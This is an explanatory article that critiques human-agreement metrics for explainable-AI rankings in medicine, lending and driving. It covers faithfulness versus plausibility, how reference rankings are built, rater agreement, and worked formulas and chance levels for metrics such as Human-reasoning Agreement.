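# Using explainable AI in safety-critical domains: what human-agreement metrics can and cannot show

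## Explanation rankings and the safety claim made for them

Explainable AI research tries to show people why a machine learning model produced a particular output. Many of its methods score the inputs to a prediction (the words of a text, a patient's measurements, the regions of an image) by how much each one mattered. Sorting the inputs by score gives an explanation ranking. Some researchers compare that ranking with a reference ranking from people or a textbook, and calculate an agreement score that measures how closely the two match. Some of them present this score as a safety measure for medicine, finance and transport.

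A heart-attack prediction illustrates both kinds of ranking. In *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices*, Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues (2025) report the work of an expert group convened by the UK medicines regulator. They built a neural network from synthetic patient records to predict who was at high risk of a heart attack. The network correctly classified Patient 1 as high risk, and an explanation method, LIME, identified diabetes, angina and weight as the most important inputs. Eight practising clinicians had already read the same record, made their own diagnosis and named the inputs that most influenced them.

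| LIME's list for Patient 1 | Clinicians who put this input in their own top three |
|---|---|
| Diabetes | 5 of 8 |
| Angina | 6 of 8 |
| Weight | 2 of 8 |

The match is looser than it looks. The researchers ran LIME ten times and kept every input that reached the top three at least once, so the list on the left is not a strict ranking. If each clinician named three inputs, 11 of their 24 choices were not on LIME's list. The clinicians were also giving their own reasons for a diagnosis. They had not examined the network and could not have known which inputs it used.

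### How a method arrives at a ranking

LIME's list is a post-hoc explanation, meaning that an analyst computes it after training, without changing the model. Such explanations are less necessary for simpler models. Alattal and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression to the same task, and its coefficients show directly that previous angina multiplied the odds of a heart attack by about 53, whereas a neural network has no coefficients that can be read this way. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) divides post-hoc methods into those that work on any model, by changing the inputs and watching the output, and those that need access to the inside of one kind of model. SHAP and LIME belong to the first group.

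SHAP divides a prediction among the inputs using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff. Each input's share measures how far it moves the prediction from the average. Suppose the average risk is 10%, and the model gives 13% when it has only a patient's age, 14% when it has only the blood pressure, and 16% when it has both. Age adds 3 points if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, so its share is the mean, 2.5. Blood pressure adds 4 or 3, so its share is 3.5. The shares sum to the 6 points that separate this patient from the average. With more inputs, SHAP averages over every order in which they could be added, or approximates that average. The ranking then sorts the shares by size and ignores their direction. In one heart-disease case from Padmanabhan and colleagues, chest pain type lowered the patient's score by 0.15 and a feature of the heart trace raised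 it by 0.14, so a ranking by size puts them next to each other even though they have opposite effects.

Some positions in a SHAP ranking are less certain than others. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) reports each input's share of the prediction as a range instead of a single number. For one patient whom the model classified as diabetic, blood glucose ranked first by a clear margin, but the order of the inputs below it was fragile.

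LIME fits a simple model to the complex model's behaviour around one case. It makes many slightly altered copies of the patient's record, runs the complex model on each, and gives more weight to the copies that most resemble the original. It then fits the simple model, usually a linear formula, to the weighted results and ranks the inputs by the size of their coefficients. Because LIME alters the copies at random, two runs on the same patient can give different rankings, so Alattal and colleagues repeated it.

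For image models, the usual explanation is a heat map, which colours the regions said to have mattered most. Grad-CAM, a common method, uses gradients to compute how strongly the score for the predicted class responds to activity in each area of a late layer of the network, then enlarges the result to cover the image. Sorting the regions by intensity gives a ranking.

These procedures measure different things, and their rankings can differ widely. *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* compared SHAP, LIME and permutation importance, which shuffles one input across patients and records the loss of accuracy. The highest correlation between methods was 0.11, on a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. If doctors' ranking matched one method's exactly, it would be almost unrelated to the other two.

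### The claim that agreement makes decisions safe

Mersha, Yigezu and Kalita (2025) state the safety claim most explicitly, in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI Techniques for Encoder-Based Language Models*. They compared six explanation methods on five language models that classify film reviews and tweets as positive or negative. For one of their four measures, "human-reasoning agreement", they checked whether each place in the explanation ranking held the same word as in the ranking that people gave.

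Appendix A of the paper illustrates the measure with an invented sentence about a "fantastic, fascinating, and delightful" film. People rank the words *fantastic, fascinating, absolutely, delightful, movie*. The explanation method gives the same order with the last two words swapped, which lowers the score from 1 to 0.6.

In the same appendix, Mersha and colleagues recommend this strictness for healthcare, finance, autonomous vehicles, aerospace, nuclear energy, defence, transport safety and legal compliance. They say that close agreement on the ranking ensures that explanations support "reliable and safe decision-making" and reduces the risk of errors. Their reason is that in these fields "misinterpreting AI predictions can lead to severe consequences".

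That reason is sound, because a doctor who misunderstands why a system raised an alarm may treat the wrong condition. But it only supports helping people understand the system correctly, and the argument in the appendix depends on the assumption that a matching ranking gives them that understanding. The experiments cannot establish this, since they cover film reviews and tweets, and none of the four measures records a decision that somebody made using an explanation.

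Other researchers draw different conclusions from the same kind of match. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (2026) counts a model as more trustworthy if it ranks haemoglobin and ferritin highest when predicting iron deficiency, as a clinician would expect. *Explaining black boxes with a SMILE* (2023), which proposes an alternative to LIME, treats agreement as evidence about the explanation rather than the model, on the grounds that a doctor and a model assessing the same scan should point to the same features.

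*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) cites a review of papers that introduced new explanation methods. Of the 181 with a quantitative evaluation, 68 tested how well the explanations fitted human expectations, the most common of twelve criteria. The regulators in the group that Alattal and colleagues describe also wanted to know whether a model's leading inputs fitted clinical knowledge before choosing it for a medical device.

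### Faithfulness and plausibility

The standard terms for distinguishing these uses come from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. An agreement score measures one form of plausibility, because it compares the explanation with what people would have picked.

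An explanation can be plausible or faithful without being both. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because the judge acts on grounds the model never used and, unlike with an absurd explanation, has no cause to doubt them. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues, 2022) likewise treats faithfulness as a requirement in medicine and plausibility as important but dispensable.

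Jacovi and Goldberg also say that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in testing faithfulness. People who need an explanation do not already understand the model, so they cannot tell whether the explanation is accurate. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) argues similarly that the human knowledge used in the comparison is independent of the model, so accurate explanations of a model that works quite differently from people will score lower.

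One exception helps explain the assumption's appeal. The SMILE paper repeats an earlier experiment with a toy model that diagnoses sickness from fever and cough and ignores congestion. People credited fever and cough but not congestion. SHAP and SMILE matched their judgments, and LIME did not. Agreement was a fair test of faithfulness in this case because the model's rule was simple and already known. The SMILE paper states this condition when it asks for experts who also have "an understanding of the model", which clinicians lack when they face a neural network with thousands of weights.

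The distinction also applies to language models that write out reasons for their own answers. According to *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), several studies find such reasons highly plausible, but most rely on human ratings or comparison with human explanations. Their results do not show whether the written reasons produced the answer.

### Three conclusions that one score cannot support

People may cite a high agreement score as proof that the explanation is faithful, that the model's reasons are sound, or that a user will make better decisions. These are separate claims, and evidence for one does not support the others.

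CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI*, a page from a research hub on AI in healthcare, says that explainable AI "explains the model, not the world". An explanation can therefore be faithful, describing perfectly what the model used, even if the model's reason was not sound.

An explanation can improve users' decisions without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system whose heat maps mark random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions marked with punctuation, and their decisions would improve, although the maps don't describe how the model works. A faithful explanation can also fail to help. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), by the same two researchers, examines models that first select some words from a text and then predict from those words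 alone, so the selection is faithful by construction. A second program could often guess the prediction at better than chance from the positions of the selected words, without seeing the words. The positions may therefore contain information about the prediction that a reader who studies the words would miss. Care workers in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) found technical explanations unintelligible even when they were correct.

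*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* proves a limit on how much human agreement with explanations can improve decisions. If explanations are equally plausible whether the model is right or wrong, they do not help the user identify its mistakes, so the user and the model together cannot be more accurate than the better of the two alone.

Crossing faithfulness with agreement gives four situations. An agreement score tells its reader which column a case falls in, and leaves the row unknown.

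| | People agree with the ranking | People disagree with the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | The model used the expected inputs, perhaps wrongly | The model used unexpected inputs, for good or bad reasons |
| **Not faithful** | A convincing ranking hides what the model used | The ranking misdescribes a model that may be sound or flawed |

Even in the most favourable case, where an explanation is faithful to the model and people agree with it, the prediction can still be wrong. Alattal and colleagues showed their expert group a patient whom the network had put at high risk with 97% confidence. LIME attributed the prediction to age over 75, atrial fibrillation, kidney disease, stroke and high weight. They considered these grounds clinically valid, but the patient's record had no heart attack. A doctor and a model could also rank the same feature as important but draw opposite conclusions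 from it. Padmanabhan and colleagues recall a risk model that had learned to treat asthma as a sign of lower risk, because hospitals give asthma patients more aggressive care. A doctor would also rank asthma as important, but as a sign of higher risk. Similarly, a lender might find that a model relies on income and existing debt, as any loan officer would, and miss that it was trained on data from boom years and predicts too few defaults. A driving system can give most weight to a pedestrian stepping off the kerb and still misjudge her walking speed.

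When people agree with an explanation that is not faithful to the model, a high agreement score is falsely reassuring. Padmanabhan and colleagues cite a pneumonia detector that relied on hospital-specific marks in chest X-rays. This is an example of a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data without being a sound basis for it. If a heat map for such a model happened to highlight the lungs, a radiologist would approve it and the shortcut would stay hidden. In a driving system, the map might highlight the pedestrian when the painted crossing triggered the brakes. An engineer who accepted that map would have no warning that the car might not brake for pedestrians where no crossing is painted. A lender whose model relies on postcodes, but whose explanations list income and debt, will give refused applicants the wrong reason. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic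 as an XAI criterion?* describes a study by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which misleading explanations raised 47 law students' trust in an unfair model for bail decisions.

When people disagree with a faithful explanation, a low agreement score may count against a good model. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of the Need for Intensive Care in Children With Pneumonia*, used hospital admissions to train a model that identified 94% of the children who needed intensive care within a day and correctly ruled out about the same share of the rest. They then compared the model's SHAP ranking, taken over all patients, with the judgement of three paediatricians. Only cardiovascular disease appeared in the top five inputs on both lists. The model gave most weight to pulse, temperature, age and blood pressure, while the doctors put immune deficiency and low oxygen first, possibly because a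 rare condition can be decisive for the few children who have it and still count for little in an average over thousands. If SHAP described this model correctly, the disagreement is not evidence that the model was wrong. In lending, an unexpected input such as the hour of the application could be a real signal of risk or an accident of the data. A driving system that reacts to brake lights two cars ahead may be using a helpful cue that the people who wrote the reference ranking left out.

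When an explanation is not faithful to the model and people disagree with it, the low score is deserved, but the fault is in the explanation and the model may be working well. A doctor could dismiss a correct warning because the reasons printed beside it make no sense. A lender could withdraw a sound model, and an engineer could spend weeks retraining a driving system when only the software that drew its heat maps was faulty. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri et al., 2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, illustrates the difficulty with two heat maps for one picture of a bird. When a map highlights an unexpected area, the viewer cannot tell whether the model relied on that area or the explanation method misreported what it relied on.

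## Choosing the human ranking that serves as the standard

An agreement score depends on both the explanation and the human reference ranking. Whoever builds the ranking has to decide who supplies it, what question they answer, what form their answers take and how to combine those answers. Each decision can change the score even when the model and its explanations stay the same.

### Who supplies the standard

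A published guideline or textbook is the easiest source to obtain. For a cancer dataset, *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025) takes seven relevant inputs from an oncology guideline, including tumour stage and hormone-receptor status, and treats one other input as irrelevant. Anyone can check such a standard, and its writers had no knowledge of the model. But the guideline doesn't rank the inputs, and neither does a risk-factor list in a cardiology textbook.

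A panel of experts can rank the exact inputs that the model receives. In *Can Physician Judgment Enhance Model Trustworthiness?* (2023), physicians agreed on one ranking of 18 items of information available before rectal cancer surgery, ordered by relevance to cancer in the pelvic lymph nodes. The researchers compared this ranking with the model's ranking for each patient. Because the physicians' ranking was the same for every patient, a model that rightly gave weight to an unusual finding in one patient would get a lower agreement score.

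Lay annotators cost less than experts and are easier to recruit in large numbers. They are a reasonable choice when a task needs only ordinary knowledge, such as judging the tone of a film review or marking the road users in a street scene, but they cannot provide the standard for clinical tasks.

Eye-tracking records where experts look, so it doesn't depend on their ability to describe their own reasoning. It needs special hardware and readers in one place, which has kept the datasets small. In *CheXthought*, Sharma, Long and colleagues (2026) used a cheaper substitute, asking 501 radiologists and trainees in 71 countries to drag a cursor over the areas they were considering while they reasoned aloud about chest X-rays. But the order in which people attend to things is a poor guide to importance. Readers reached tubes, pacemakers and other devices within their first four marked points in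 65% of cases, but pneumonia in only about 5%. Devices stand out on an X-ray, so a ranking based on what readers attended to first would put them above the disease.

The newest candidates are multimodal models, which accept images as well as text. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) gave 14 of them adapted versions of five earlier studies with human participants. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is −1 for a fully reversed order, to compare how the models and the humans ranked the explanation types. The average correlation was 0.65. Three of the studies had only three types to rank, so swapping two adjacent types lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.5.

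A model can rank explanation types correctly even if its scores are wrong, as long as its errors are similar for each type. In one of the human studies, people answered 63.6% of test questions correctly after one type of explanation and 61.4% after another. A model that overestimated these figures by 5 and 6 points would keep the order, but one that overestimated them by 5 and 8 would reverse it. In a study where the human results differed little between types, two of the 14 models ranked the types in mostly the reverse order. Kenny and colleagues recommend using such models to complement user testing, not replace it.

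Their result concerns types of explanation, so it does not show that a model can rank the inputs to a prediction as people would. In *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025), GPT-4 did rank inputs, and its rankings closely matched a human's, but that human was a single language-processing researcher. In *ReXVQA* (2025), three radiologists answering questions about X-rays agreed with each other more than with the AI models. Newer models may do better. Before substituting a model for experts, a team can check whether it agrees with the experts about as much as they agree with each other.

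### What the raters are asked

A rater can say which inputs matter for the right answer, or which inputs the model seems to have used. Most reference rankings record the first. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that comparing such a ranking with an explanation assumes that an accurate model reached its predictions for the intended reasons. They therefore recommend scoring only predictions that are correct and sufficiently confident. This makes the assumption more plausible, but a model that relies on a shortcut can also be correct and confident. The restriction also excludes the model's mistakes, which matter most for safety.

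To answer the second question, raters need to see how the model behaves. In *Explainability for Embedding AI*, Weber (2025) had participants use LIME and SHAP to investigate a model of housing data and then rank the three most important inputs. Such rankings show what people learned from the explanations. Using them to score the same explanations would be circular, because a misleading explanation that people read correctly would get a perfect score.

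At a seminar reported in *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025), Timo Speith asked researchers to be clearer about whether they are measuring understanding of the explanation, the output or the model. Peter Clark, at the same seminar, defined an explanation as an argument for why a conclusion is valid, which need not describe what the model did. A ranking of what matters for the right answer is a standard for explanations in Clark's sense, but it does not test whether an explanation is faithful to what the model did.

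### Ranking, marking, rating and combining

A full ranking makes raters order inputs even when they consider them equally important. Rating each input separately avoids this. Liu and colleagues had their three paediatricians rate each input on a five-point scale, then sorted the inputs by average rating. In *Learning Latent Space Representations to Predict Patient Outcomes*, five physicians rated 30 inputs in shuffled order, without knowing where the model had ranked them. The researchers had drawn these inputs from the top, middle and bottom of the model's list, so the physicians also judged inputs that the model hardly used.

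For images, text and signals, raters usually mark the relevant parts, which gives an unordered set. Raters can also judge the model's explanation directly. In *Graph neural networks for networked analysis of gestational diabetes risk factors*, three experts reviewed the model's top ten factors for each patient, and a factor passed if two of them found it clinically plausible. This method is quick, but it cannot reveal important factors that the model left out. People may also accept a listed factor they would never have named themselves.

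Asking people to rate explanations can give different results from asking them to mark the images. In *Anatomy-Grounded Weakly Supervised Prompt Tuning for Chest X-ray Latent Diffusion Models* (2025), two radiologists rated heat maps from 1 to 5. Their ratings had correlations of only 0.46 and 0.43 with how well the maps overlapped boxes that annotators had drawn around the disease.

The team can combine several people's answers by averaging their ratings, taking a majority vote or having them discuss the case until they agree. Averaging reduces the effect of individual quirks. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) collected 2,004 sets of ratings from 167 lay participants, about 24 for each explanation. Individual raters agreed poorly, and the averages were more reliable, but only modestly reliable. An average can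 also hide disagreement. If one doctor rates an input 1 and another rates it 5, the average is 3, the same as if both had thought it moderately important. When people mark regions, keeping only the area that everyone marked gives a smaller target than keeping everything that anyone marked. It is therefore worth storing the individual answers along with the combined standard.

### Agreement among the raters

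To measure how far raters agree, at least two of them must work on the same cases without conferring. The team then scores one rater against another with the formula it will use for the model. Published results are often low:

- Fourteen eye clinicians rated heat maps of retinal scans in *Quantitative and Qualitative Evaluation of Explainable Deep Learning Methods for Ophthalmic Diagnosis* (2020). Most pairs had a Spearman correlation of around 0.5. The best pair reached 0.76, and two pairs were slightly negative.
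- In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, no pair of clinicians reached 0.4 on weighted kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.
- Four annotators marked relevant passages of text for *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026). They agreed well on one dataset, moderately on two and generally poorly on the rest, although only three examples per dataset went to all four.

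Agreement also varies with the condition being assessed. Sharma and colleagues found a kappa of 0.92 between radiologists on whether an X-ray showed a collapsed lung, but only 0.30 on whether it showed pneumonia. A single kappa for all conditions would hide this difference.

Intersection over union (IoU) measures how closely two people agree on location. It is the area both marked divided by the area at least one marked. Across 56,248 pairs of readings, the mean IoU was 0.60. For example, if two radiologists each mark 100 squares on an X-ray and 75 are the same, they cover 125 squares together, so their IoU is 75/125, or 0.60. A heat map that highlights 100 squares, 75 of which the first radiologist marked, also has an IoU of 0.60 with that radiologist.

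The score of 0.60 means that the heat map matches the first radiologist as closely as a colleague does, though it might look mediocre on its own. The score gives no reason to prefer the colleague's marks, but it also doesn't show that the model used the highlighted squares. No heat map can score perfectly against both radiologists, because they marked different areas. The highest possible average in this example is 0.80. A map that highlights all 125 squares reaches it, scoring 100/125 against each radiologist.

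The 0.60 from Sharma and colleagues comes from cursor traces over whole X-rays, so it is not a benchmark for outlines of a single tumour. The human figure has to come from the same task as the model's. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) compare radiologists and models on the same task for 520 findings on chest X-rays. When radiologists picked the most representative point of a finding, it fell inside the reference outline 88.8% of the time. The peak of the Grad-CAM heat map fell inside the outline for 57.5% of findings with one model and 38.1% with another.

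### Expert annotation in practice

A study of heart recordings illustrates these choices. CineECG turns a standard 12-lead electrocardiogram (ECG) into a path through a three-dimensional model of the heart. *Validating the Clinical Utility of CineECG 3D Reconstructions through Cross-Modal Feature Attribution* (Dobiczek, Mozolewski and colleagues, 2026) examines whether explanations of an ECG model match expert judgement better after projection onto this path.

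Two experts examined 20 recordings, half normal, on a website that hid the original diagnosis and the model's prediction. They gave their own diagnosis and marked the stretches of signal that mattered, in windows of at least 25 milliseconds early in the heartbeat and 50 milliseconds later. When an expert marked a single instant, the researchers extended it by 10 milliseconds in each direction. They scored the explanations with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the length of the overlap between the two sets of marks divided by the sum of their lengths. The ordinary ECG explanations scored 0.47 and the projected ones 0.56.

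Hiding the prediction was a good precaution because it kept the model from influencing the experts. But the researchers chose the explanation method, processing and cut-off for "important" that gave the best Dice score on the same 20 recordings, so both figures are probably too high. They don't report how well the two experts agreed with each other, so we can't tell whether 0.56 is close to the human level. It may also not be far above the score of a trivial explanation. If the experts had marked a third of the signal, an explanation that marked all of it would score 0.50.

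The projected explanations also matched the experts better when the model's diagnosis was wrong (0.57) than when it was right (0.50). Dobiczek and colleagues suggest that the explanation can locate the abnormality even when the model misclassifies it. With so few recordings, the difference may be due to chance, but it does not support the idea that a high agreement score indicates a correct prediction.

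### How the form of the standard changes the winner

The form of the standard can change which explanation method ranks first, even when everyone agrees on which region matters. In *Unpacking the Evaluators*, Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia (2026) derived four standards from one outline of each target: the whole region, its boundary, a box around it and a point inside it. They tested four explanation methods on artificial shapes in two and three dimensions, brain MRI scans and chest CT scans. "Soft" scores use the strength of the heat map at every point, while "hard" scores first reduce the map to a yes or no at each point, in this comparison by keeping the strongest 10%.

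The table shows which method had the best average over four metrics on two of the datasets.

| Standard | 2D shapes, soft | 2D shapes, hard | Brain MRI, soft | Brain MRI, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region | Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients | Guided Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM |
| Boundary | Guided Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM |
| Box | Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM |
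| Point | Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients | Guided Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM |

On the brain scans, switching from soft to hard scores changed which method ranked best for every form of the standard. On the shapes, a developer who tried all eight combinations of standard and metric could present any of three methods as the best. Fixing the standard and the metric before seeing the results prevents this kind of selection.

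Karagoz and colleagues also checked whether soft and hard scores agreed on which of the four standards suited each method best. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, and averaged it over the methods.

| Dataset | Kendall's tau | Methods whose best-fitting standard changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2D shapes | 0.67 | 1 of 4 |
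| Brain MRI | 0.42 | 1 of 4 |
| 3D shapes | 0.42 | 2 of 4 |
| Chest CT | −0.17 | 3 of 4 |

Four standards make six pairs, so reversing one pair would give a value of 0.67. The negative value for chest CT means that more pairs were reversed than kept in order, though only 50 of those scans had annotations.

### What a human ranking leaves out

A ranking by importance leaves out the direction of an effect, which was the problem in the asthma example. *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models* (2023) separately compares the signs of the inputs' contributions for each patient. A reference ranking can support the same check if raters also state a direction for each input.

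Interactions between inputs are harder to include in a ranking. Two medicines may each be safe alone but dangerous together. A doctor might rank both highly for that reason, and a model that had learned only to add a little risk for each might rank them the same way. The two rankings would match even though the model had not learned that the combination is dangerous. Raters can name important combinations, but a score that compares single inputs will not count them.

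A strict order also misrepresents inputs that carry nearly the same information. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) compares SHAP rankings across 50 models trained on the same breast cancer data. The largest perimeter and largest area of the cell nuclei, which are almost perfectly correlated, swapped places in 48% of comparisons. If the reference ranking puts perimeter first, a model gains or loses points almost at random. Allowing ties, or treating such inputs as a group, removes this source of noise.

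Finally, experts cannot rank a signal highly if they don't know that it matters. The model in *Explanation of Machine Learning Models Using Shapley Additive Explanation* (2021), built on hospital data, ranked the ratio of two blood proteins sixth, which clinicians had not expected. In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, a model used snacking and how often patients ate, which standard clinical scores usually leave out. That was a small, single-centre study, so only further data on patient outcomes can show whether the signals are real.

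## Computing the agreement score

Once the reference ranking is settled, researchers score how closely the explanation ranking matches it. They use many formulas, and the same pair of rankings can score 1.0 on one and close to 0 on another. A reported score means little without the formula, the length of the lists and the score a random ranking would get.

### Correlations over the whole ranking

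Spearman's correlation uses the distance *d* between an input's positions in the two rankings. For *n* inputs without ties, the formula is:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

Suppose people rank five inputs in the order A, B, C, D, E and the explanation ranks them A, B, C, E, D. D and E are each one place out, so Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Because the formula squares the distances, one input far out of place lowers the score more than several slightly out of place.

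Kendall's correlation counts pairs of inputs instead:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / (all pairs)

Five inputs form ten pairs. Only D and E have changed order, so Kendall's correlation is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) use the share of pairs in the same order, which they call pairwise rank agreement. Here it is 0.9. Without ties, Kendall's correlation is twice that share minus one.

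Both correlations give every part of the ranking equal weight, which is a drawback for long texts. If only ten words matter in a 200-word review, about 90% of the pairs consist of two words that don't matter, so Kendall's correlation depends mostly on how those words are ranked.

### Overlap at the top of the list

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists about what makes two explanations of the same prediction disagree. Of these, 21 named a difference in the top inputs, 19 in the direction of an input's effect, and 18 in the order of the top inputs. All but one thought importance values from different methods were not directly comparable, which is a good reason to compare rankings instead. The interviews were about comparing explanations with each other, but the same formulas work when one of the rankings comes from people.

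Top-k overlap, which Krishna and colleagues call feature agreement, is the number of inputs in both top-k lists divided by k. The Jaccard index divides the same count by the number of distinct inputs across the two lists. Two lists of five that share four inputs have a top-k overlap of 4/5 = 0.80 and a Jaccard index of 4/6 = 0.67. Neither measure depends on the order within the lists. *Unified Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2024) warns that a large k inflates the score. When k equals the total number of inputs, the overlap is always 1.

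Rank agreement is stricter because it counts an input only if it has the same position in both top-k lists. The number of such inputs is again divided by k. A B C E D has three inputs in place, so it scores 0.6. Krishna and colleagues also define a version in which both the position and the direction of the effect must match.

### Marked words and marked regions

People often mark the important words without ranking them, and ordinary average precision suits such references. It averages the precision at each marked word in the explanation's ranking, where precision is the share of words up to and including that word that people marked. If an explanation places three marked words first, third and fifth, the precisions are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/5, and the score is 0.76. If people marked all five words in a list of five, every order scores 1.0, because no unmarked word can come before a marked one.

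For images, the reference is usually an outlined region. Suppose a radiologist outlines 50 squares of an X-ray, the heat map highlights 40, and 30 of them coincide:

- Intersection over union is 30/60 = 0.50, because the two together cover 60 squares.
- The Dice coefficient is (2 × 30)/(50 + 40) = 0.67.
- Precision is the share of the highlighted area that the radiologist outlined, or 30/40 = 0.75.
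- Recall is the share of the outlined area that the map highlighted, or 30/50 = 0.60.

Dice is higher than intersection over union for any partial match, so comparing one study's Dice score with another's intersection over union is misleading. All four measures need a cut-off for what counts as highlighted. Dembinsky and colleagues describe a common alternative that adds up the importance values inside the outline and often divides the sum by the total.

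Explanation methods can also rank the parts of an image, but the size of the parts matters. Krishna and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between LIME and a version of SHAP, both of which ranked whole segments of a picture. For two gradient-based methods that ranked single pixels, it was 0.001. The two comparisons also used different methods, so they don't show how much of the gap is due to the size of the parts.

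### The Human-reasoning Agreement metric

Mersha and colleagues designed their metric, Human-reasoning Agreement, because they believe two sets of importance scores can look similar even when the most important words differ. They cite *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) as an example of this limitation, but that study already used ordinary average precision, which is calculated from the ranking. Their metric adds the requirement that a word be at exactly the same rank in both lists.

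The calculation for one text has five steps:

1. People rank the words that matter most.
2. The explanation method's importance scores produce a second ranking.
3. At each rank k, rel(k) is 1 if both lists have the same word there, and 0 otherwise.
4. The precision P(k) is the number of matches up to and including rank k, divided by k.
5. The score is the sum of P(k) × rel(k) over all ranks, divided by n.

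The final figure is the mean over all texts.

In the paper's example about the "fantastic" film, the first three ranks match, each with a precision of 1, and the last two add nothing. The score is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/5 = 0.6.

If the first two words swap places instead, the other three still match, but the score falls to 0.29. The matches come at ranks 3, 4 and 5, where the precision is 1/3, 2/4 and 3/5. A mismatch at the top therefore scores nothing itself and also reduces the value of every later match.

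The table compares five explanation rankings with the human order A B C D E. Top-5 overlap and ordinary average precision are 1.0 in every row.

| Explanation ranking | Human-reasoning Agreement | Rank agreement | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A B C E D | 0.60 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| B A C D E | 0.29 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| B A D C E | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| E A B C D | 0.00 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
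| E D C B A | 0.07 | 0.2 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

The last row is a complete reversal, yet it scores higher on Human-reasoning Agreement than B A D C E, which only swaps two pairs of neighbours. The reversal leaves C at rank 3, and a match there adds more to the score than the match at rank 5 in B A D C E. E A B C D scores 0 because moving E to the front shifts every other input, even though A, B, C and D are still in the right order. A low score therefore doesn't show whether the two rankings were nearly the same or completely opposed.

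The paper also defines *n* inconsistently. The main text defines it as the number of words the explanation method retrieves, and the appendix defines it as the number of words people considered relevant. If people rank five words and the method returns ten, of which the first five match exactly, the score is 0.5 under the first definition and 1.0 under the second.

A similar problem affects rel(k). The equation cited in the main text counts a word if it appears anywhere in the list, while the worked example counts it only at the same rank. Under the looser rule, the film example would score 1.0 instead of 0.6. Anyone who adopts the metric should state both choices.

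### What a random ranking would score

The chance level for Human-reasoning Agreement follows from its formula. Suppose the explanation contains the same five words as the human list, in random order. The probability that a given rank matches is 1/5, and the probability that two given ranks both match is 1/5 × 1/4 = 1/20. The expected value of P(k) × rel(k) is therefore:

(1/k) × (1/5 + (k − 1)/20)

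For ranks 1 to 5, this gives 0.200, 0.125, 0.100, 0.0875 and 0.080. These sum to 0.5925, and dividing by 5 gives a chance level of about 0.12. Of the 120 possible orders, 44 have no word in the matching position and score 0. Only the identical order and A B C E D score 0.6 or more.

The chance level falls as the lists get longer, from about 0.27 for three shared words to about 0.04 for ten. It also falls if the explanation can choose words that people left out. For example, five words drawn at random from a tweet of 20 would score about 0.02 on average.

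Other measures have quite different chance levels:

| Measure | Average score of a random ranking | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman, Kendall | 0 | 0 for any number of inputs |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 0.5 | 0.5 for any number of inputs |
| Top-k overlap | k divided by the number of inputs | 0.71 for the top 5 of 7 |
| Rank agreement | 1 divided by the number of inputs | 0.14 for 7 inputs |
| Ordinary average precision | Somewhat above the share of words marked | 0.57 if people marked 10 words of 20 |
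| Share of a heat map inside the outline | The outline's share of the image | 0.30 if the outline covers 30% |

The top-k example comes from an experiment by Krishna and colleagues on COMPAS, a dataset that describes criminal defendants using seven inputs. They compared the top five inputs and treated an overlap below 0.75 as a real disagreement. Random rankings would have an average overlap of 0.71, just below that threshold. The overlap could never be less than 0.6, because any two sets of five inputs chosen from seven share at least three.

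The example for ordinary average precision matches the tweets that Atanasova and colleagues used, in which people marked about ten of roughly 20 words. In their film reviews, people marked about 56 of 835 words, so the chance level is about 0.07. A score of 0.5 would be worse than random for a typical tweet but very good for a typical review.

*Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) compared explanations with a random baseline on a fact-checking task and a task about whether one sentence follows from another. Explanations that scored single words often agreed with people less than the random baseline did.

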